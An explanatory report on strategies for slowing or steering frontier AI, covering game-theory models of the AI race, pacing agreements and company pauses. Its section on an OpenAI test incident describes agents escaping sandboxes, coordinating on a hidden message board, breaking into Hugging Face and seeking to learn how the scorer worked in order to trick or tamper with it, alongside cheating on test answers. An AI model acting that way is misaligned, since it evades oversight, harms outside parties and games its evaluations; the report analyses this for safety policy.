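# Competing strategies for steering advanced AI: coordinated restraint, regulation and a different technological path

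## The strategies and the problem they address

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to build artificial intelligence that can do more and more of the intellectual work people do. Some researchers, company leaders, campaigners and politicians think this competition is dangerous and want to change its course, but they disagree about how. Some want the developers, or the states behind them, to slow down or stop together. Some want national law to govern what companies may build, and some want developers to build a different kind of AI. Not everyone sees a need for change.

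Each proposal rests on a theory of change, an account of how an actor would use a lever to change people's behaviour and so bring about a wanted outcome. For example, a parliament (the actor) fines drivers who do not wear seat belts (the lever), more drivers wear them (the changed behaviour) and fewer people die on the roads (the outcome). Any step can fail. The parliament may never pass the law, the police may not enforce it, drivers may prefer to risk the fine, or the belts may not save lives.

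### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Engineers create a model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times over large quantities of data, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They then test the model to find out what it can do. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed".

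Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and measure its rate in FLOP per second. Compute matters to policy because large amounts of it require specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make.

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out sequences of actions with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to fix a faulty program runs commands, reads the results and chooses what to try next.

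AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. In the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the non-profit Future of Life Institute defines it more narrowly as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. This definition excludes both a brilliant chess program and a broadly knowledgeable assistant that needs constant supervision. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

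Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Pachocki distinguishes between a system failing to pursue its assigned goal and a system pursuing that goal in ways that violate broader principles, which may happen especially in situations unlike those in its training. Developers can reward good conduct in the cases they think of, but they cannot be sure how a model will generalize to other cases.

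In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The idea was speculation for decades.

### AI that helps to build its successors

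By 2026 part of that loop existed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its model made the program about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude remained much weaker at choosing which problems to work on, and Anthropic states that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

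The division of labour at OpenAI looked similar. People still set research priorities and decided whether to scale up or deploy a system, according to Fortune (2026), and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The companies have an interest in reporting impressive numbers, so an outside check carries more weight. The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's main figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on standard tests had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of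 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Human researchers still controlled the process.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the finding on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The finding also does not apply straightforwardly to other companies. OpenAI's progress sped up steeply in 2026 too, but the company credited this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

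### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how both barriers failed. Without being told to by a human, agents left messages for each other in a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

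METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents' motive, as far as their written reasoning shows, was to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the right answers by cheating. In their reasoning, they mistakenly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way, and the most common reason given for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's version of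 the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained nothing. A few agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It also admitted that the monitoring it used elsewhere had not been running on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One of its teams had already noticed agents using a message board in late May.

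People drew very different lessons from this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) told the story as the rise of "three consecutive secret AI civilizations".

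That language annoyed some scientists. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Gary Marcus (2026) reprints a reply by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness and objects that agents do not want, feel or sacrifice anything, and that writing as if they did draws attention away from lax sandboxing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, went further in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, arguing that when OpenAI advertises how dangerous its technology is, it implies that the technology is powerful and worth investing in.

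OpenAI's findings give some support to both sides. When the company reran the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. That fits the view that OpenAI had simply been careless. But the company also found that attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code had become more frequent during training, and that training had then reinforced them. A better sandbox would contain that tendency without removing it. The independent investigators cannot settle how much each factor mattered, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. As Platformer pointed out, nothing had obliged OpenAI to disclose this much.

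### Three families of strategy

Coordinated restraint means that developers or states accept a limit together, so that nobody falls behind by complying. The limit can be mild or severe. Amodei proposes pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A halt stops the development of more capable general AI until stated conditions are met. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion (2026) for an international prohibition, which would make building superintelligence illegal.

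Regulation relies on a government's authority over the companies in its territory and does not need their agreement. It ranges from disclosure requirements to outright bans. A different technological path is meant to change what developers build. One version is Tool AI, which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability.

The table gives one example of each as a chain.

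| Family | Actor | Lever | Changed behaviour | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated restraint | Frontier companies in democratic countries (Amodei) | Common limits on the pace of progress, with outside evaluators inside each company | Each company takes longer to align and safeguard its models, because its rivals do the same | Safety work keeps up with capabilities |
| Regulation | A national government (Pachocki) | A mandatory safety standard that developers must meet before going further | Companies hold back from more capable models until they can show that they meet it | Capabilities grow only as fast as confidence in their safety |
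| A different technological path | Lawmakers (Aguirre) | Strict liability for harm from systems that combine autonomy, generality and superior intelligence, with protection from it for more limited ones | Developers put their money into Tool AI | People get better medicine and science without AGI |

Advocates usually combine these families of strategies. The Tool AI chain above, for example, begins with a law. Amodei expects some forms of coordination between companies to be legally difficult without government support, while Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. Combining strategies makes one depend on another. If companies may coordinate only once a government lets them, their restraint also fails when the government does nothing.

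### Where people disagree

Much of the argument over strategy comes from older disagreements about AI itself, starting with how likely a catastrophe is and what it would look like. Miotti fears human extinction. Aguirre adds the concentration of power in a few companies, mass disruption of work, and war between states that fear losing the race. He thinks many of these dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. Anyone who agrees will consider a slowdown to give alignment research more time inadequate, even if it succeeded.

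Estimates of timing differ just as widely. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts predicted. Anthropic considers it possible, though unlikely, that progress will stall. Slower institutions have time to act if Naam is right, but if Cotra's extrapolation is anywhere near right, a treaty that takes years to negotiate will come too late, and what companies and governments can do within months matters most.

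The choice between pacing and prohibition largely reflects how hard people think alignment is, since extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Pachocki is less sure that alignment will progress faster than capabilities. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and he reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight.

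The strategies must also account for rival countries. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government, including its own, and cites nuclear non-proliferation as an agreement that also once looked out of reach. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones only to the extent that it is possible, and takes seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. In Amodei's view, not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers.

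Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Pachocki says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure from other people's AI. Aguirre answers that tools short of AGI can deliver the benefits people want.

Some influential people oppose a change of course. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump opposed it. People may take this position because they think catastrophe is improbable or distant, trust companies to fix faults as they appear, or believe that restraint would only hand the lead to a rival. People who doubt superintelligence may still want changes. Seth, who dismisses talk of agents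 with feelings and desires, concluded from the Hugging Face incident that evaluation and sandboxing need to improve massively.

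## Why developers and states race, and when restraint pays

Every proposal for restraint faces the objection that whoever stops alone will fall behind. A company that slows down gives its competitors time to overtake it, and a government that holds back its own companies may leave a hostile government with the most powerful technology in the world. Developers raise this objection themselves. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said such an agreement is very hard to enforce.

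Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to test the objection. It distinguishes two situations in which rivals race even though each would prefer that nobody did. The two look the same from outside, but the rivals race for different reasons and different remedies work.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Promising to stay silent doesn't help, because each gains by breaking the promise even when certain that the other will keep it.

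In a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will turn up does best by settling for a rabbit. Once they trust each other, neither has a reason to cheat.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence resembles a stag hunt, because racing would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the race could be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both bear a cost.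 The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds that cost. Otherwise, mutual caution is stable as well as mutual acceleration, as in a stag hunt.

### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose to race or to halt, with illustrative payoffs. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it −5, so a race that each is equally likely to win is worth 2.5 on average. If both halt, each gets 2. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster worth −100 to each.

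A state that races while its rival halts wins unless disaster strikes, so its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. The table gives one state's expected value for each combination of choices.

| Who races | Expected value | *p* = 0.2% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only this state | 10 − 110*p* | 9.8 | 4.5 | −1 | −12 |
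| Both | 2.5 − 102.5*p* | 2.3 | −2.6 | −7.8 | −18 |
| Only the rival | −5 − 95*p* | −5.2 | −9.8 | −14.5 | −24 |

Below a probability of about 0.5%, both states prefer an even race to a mutual halt, so they have nothing to negotiate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this case *Deadlock*.

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma between about 0.5% and 7.3%. At 5%, for example, each state gets 2 if both halt and −2.6 if both race, but a state can get 4.5 by racing if its rival has halted.

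When the probability of disaster exceeds about 7.3%, the game becomes a stag hunt. At 10%, racing against a halted rival is worth −1, so halting is the best reply to a rival who halts. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, since it yields −7.8 rather than −14.5. A state that halts alone is exposed to the same disaster, and it loses the race if the disaster doesn't happen. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a racing rival at every probability short of certainty, so fear of disaster cannot stop a race by itself.

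How sure must a state be that its rival will halt? If it puts the chance at *q*, halting is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*)(−5 − 95*p*) and racing is worth *q*(10 − 110*p*) + (1 − *q*)(2.5 − 102.5*p*). The two are equal when

*q* = 7.5(1 − *p*) / (102.5*p* − 0.5).

This gives about 69% at *p* = 10% and 30% at *p* = 20%. The states need less trust in each other when both think the race is more dangerous.

### What verification and shared beliefs contribute

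Verification, or checking that a rival is keeping to a limit, raises a state's confidence that the rival has halted. How much confidence the state needs before it halts too depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. Restraint requires both states to consider that risk high enough. If one puts the probability of disaster at 10% and the other at 5%, the second will race whatever happens, and the first, knowing this, will race too.

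In the prisoner's dilemma at 5%, a state that is certain its rival will halt still gains 2.5 by racing. A penalty larger than 2.5 would remove the incentive to cheat. So would a rival that noticed the breach and resumed racing at once, because the cheating state would then be in an even race, worth −2.6, instead of racing alone. Fast detection can therefore deter cheating as well as reassure each state that the other has halted.

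Fudenberg and Koh model how a race between two companies depends on how quickly each detects that the other has stopped. If detection is immediate, the companies develop the technology up to a definite threshold and then stop. If it is slow enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither company gains by departing alone), and disaster is then certain. Each company may also suspect that the other will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster, and better detection can at first make matters worse, because each company loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. The model treats stopping as irreversible, but real companies can restart, so monitoring would have to last as long as the halt.

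Repeated dealings may also help. Abraham and colleagues model countries that invest over many rounds, any of which could bring AGI, and that punish a breach by accelerating permanently. Restraint can last if it leaves countries better off than mutual acceleration until AGI arrives, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Once AGI looks close, the threat of later punishment deters much less. Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In Root's models of the United States and China, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome and repeated play makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

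### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. Their two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race or pause. Four variables determine the answer:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
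- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) falls on both states. A cost of 1 is as large as the benefit of winning safely.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) measures how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins causes none. Pausing alongside a rival who pauses is then in a state's interest when

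*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1,

where *L* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice.

Under the formula, two equally capable states with a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

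If the frontrunner has a large lead, with a 95% chance of winning, pausing can be worthwhile for it even alone, but the laggard still prefers to race unless the cost exceeds about 3.9. Pausing alone is never worthwhile in the earlier example, but it can be here because a careful frontrunner may still win, and its victory prevents the disaster.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model has only two players, who move once and agree on how bad a disaster would be, and that it treats each country as a single decision-maker. Their formulas also assume that when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win the race safely. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a careful one, and is of little use for assessing a prohibition under which nobody gets superintelligence.

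The paper's claim that the conditions for a moratorium are getting closer is weaker than its mathematics. The claim rests on open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. One of the paper's examples is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

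### How much the winner gains

The case for racing is strongest if a small lead would be decisive. The LessWrong essay quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that a country months behind could stay behind permanently, and that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy. He also observed that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will see that military and economic supremacy is at stake. This is a good reason to doubt that alarm alone will bring cooperation, because believing in the power of superintelligence can raise both the fear of disaster and the value of winning.

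In the worked example, if winning were worth 50 instead of 10 and nothing else changed except the average value of an even race, the prisoner's dilemma would extend up to a disaster probability of 32% instead of 7.3%. The essay correctly points out that a greater fear of losing does not move that border, but the fear does make trust harder. If losing were worth −50 instead of −5, a state facing a 10% risk of disaster would need to be 90% sure that its rival would hold back, up from 69%.

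Hunter Ash, whom the essay also quotes, argues that nuclear deterrence offers no precedent. A country can build nuclear weapons, leave them unused and retaliate if attacked, but a country that refrains from building superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of disaster is well above 50%. The essay replies that 50% is the right threshold only if disaster is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. A reader objected that leaders might value winning far more than this suggests, for example because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

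Other critics of racing doubt that the winner would get the benefits it expects. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States could be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. Aschenbrenner had presented a lead as a safety margin because the leader could use some of that time to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms it was offered, and that the US government would use the time for safety.

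Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond to any bid for dominance with sabotage, and propose to build a system of deterrence on that threat. If they are right, a lone racer cannot count on winning. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, and they note that cyberattacks might not be enough. A threat will not deter a government that doubts it. Even so, a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, could turn into a war. On the other hand, Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable.

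A related belief is that a country should drop safety rules to win the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow developers enough to matter, and if arriving first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, fell from 9.3% to 1.7%, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure.

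Restraint becomes easier if leads are short. With winning worth 5 and losing worth 0, the game in the example stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of disaster exceeds about 2.9%. At 10%, a state needs to be only 23% sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to pay. But Abiri's figures predate AI's substantial speedup of AI research, and a lead may not shrink in the same way if it helps the leader advance faster. The gap also closed while China's developers were working at full speed, and a country that halts cannot expect to catch up until it starts again.

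### Whether the rival is racing

In the worked example, racing is always the best reply to a rival who races, so a mistaken belief that a rival is racing can start a race that neither side wanted. Rendall and colleagues think the United States is at risk of this mistake. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States.

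Public behaviour is limited evidence about a secretive government, and some Chinese companies do want to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A company's plan does not amount to a national race, but that distinction will not greatly reassure an American official who distrusts China.

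### More players, and politics at home

Most of these models have only two players, which makes restraint look easier to achieve than it would be with more. Suppose a state in the worked example faces five rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the halt by racing. To be 69% sure that all five will halt, the state must be about 93% sure of each.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race among companies. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates for everyone. In a scenario with three racing companies, the move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three adopt the same limit on the share of computing power they devote to capability research,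 the move takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. A company that adopts the limit alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. In the model, each company also races harder as the number of companies grows.

Those percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit of delay depends on safety researchers using the time well. If all the danger came from having powerful systems in use, and at a constant rate, moving slowly would only prolong it.

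Domestic politics can also discourage restraint. Roussel and colleagues note that a US governing party faces a presidential election every four years, so a policy that is good for the country can be bad for its leaders. The downsides of a halt are immediate, but voters never see the disaster it prevents. Abiri adds that American companies and politicians have found the threat of China a useful argument against regulation, so some of the people who describe the race also gain from it.

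People may also be less cautious than the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants often chose a faster, unsafe option even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%, and that falling behind made unsafe choices more likely. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how governments make decisions, but the result gives little support to the hope that danger automatically makes competitors careful.

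### How likely disaster is

Someone who thinks disaster very unlikely can accept all of this reasoning and still prefer to race. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk, a figure they chose based on surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, while median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5%. In the worked example, a 5% risk produces a prisoner's dilemma and a 15% risk produces a stag hunt. Nobody can measure the true risk, and two governments would have to reach similar estimates of it.

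Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share what they learn about alignment even without an agreement, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing makes a race less deadly, but it can also make a halt harder to keep. If safety research cuts the probability of disaster in the worked example from 10% to 5%, the expected value of a mutual race improves from −7.8 to −2.6. But this also turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, so two states that could have kept a halt through trust alone would need penalties, or detection fast enough to make cheating pointless.

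## Companies slowing down together

Campaigners asked developers to slow down together well before any developer agreed. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk started a new AI company the same year.

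Critics questioned how useful the extra time would be, since six months of studying GPT-4 might teach researchers little about much stronger systems. Some also feared an overhang. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they could train a far larger model as soon as it ended, and progress would come in one leap instead of several smaller steps.

### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause takes effect only if a particular problem arises. Anthropic adopted a version called a responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Under such a policy, a company names in advance the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards each one requires. If a model shows one of these capabilities before its safeguards are ready, the company stops until they are. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the approach in *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* (2023), partly because the company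 knows what it must do to resume.

The drawback is that the company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. Its promise also does not bind its competitors.

### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

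Amodei published his plan on 12 September. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

The plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing access to a company, much as its employees do. Amodei wants them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic was able to commit to this step alone because, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out, it requires no coordination between competitors.

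Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In Holland & Knight's example of a capability checkpoint, a developer whose model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate would have to meet specified alignment requirements before developing it further or deploying it. Companies could also limit their training compute, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint delays only companies whose safeguards are behind their capabilities, while a compute limit slows every company that would otherwise have used more. Compute is easier to count, but a company can still advance by using it more efficiently.

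Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei names China as the main partner. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips during the talks.

Amodei thinks researchers could use extra time far better now than in 2023. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) lists the work Amodei wants done in that time: alignment, security, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He also wants to give the public time to decide how society should use the technology.

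### The race to the top

Anthropic builds frontier models while warning about them. Amodei justifies this with what he calls the race to the top, in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful too. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques the company publishes, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the whole industry. Its good practices also attract staff, which presses competitors to match them. Amodei says that when recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

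Amodei admits that although a company has more influence when it is ahead, staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He argues that the benefits have outweighed the harm, and cites Anthropic's record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or much of its lead for safety. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to insist on leading.

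Recruitment pressure probably works best for practices that are a small burden compared with the staff or customers they attract. A company that delayed for long could lose its market position, and a rival that copied it would suffer the same loss. The race to the top may therefore spread risk reports and outside testing much more easily than long delays, which is why Amodei also needs an agreement.

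Amodei does not want that agreement to become a halt, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to forgo, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if it included everyone. Such a pause would also bind authoritarian states, so any objection to it would have to rest on the benefits of AI or on confidence in alignment.

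### What the other companies promised

The heads of three rival developers responded on the day the essay appeared. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, the most definite commitment of the three. Musk, who now runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had proposed that competitors review each other's models before release. Hassabis said the essay pointed to the right path and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body that would test frontier models. In Sharma's account, all three endorsed a direction, but none named a rate of progress that his company would not exceed.

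Altman thought the companies could start without waiting for the law to change. In a policy statement that month, OpenAI promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier companies, with or without government support, and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, was less enthusiastic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product.

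### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work without any agreement. For two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model the company was preparing, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to a responsible scaling policy.

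During that time, OpenAI staff attacked their own research systems to find weaknesses, and expanded monitoring. The largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

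OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet its alignment standards. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

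OpenAI wants to make such checks routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal, because new and unexpected behaviour appears at each level of capability.

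These pauses show that a company facing fierce competition will sometimes pause on its own when its safeguards have failed. But they lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI spent much of that time repairing its containment, whereas Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research.

### The White House Accord

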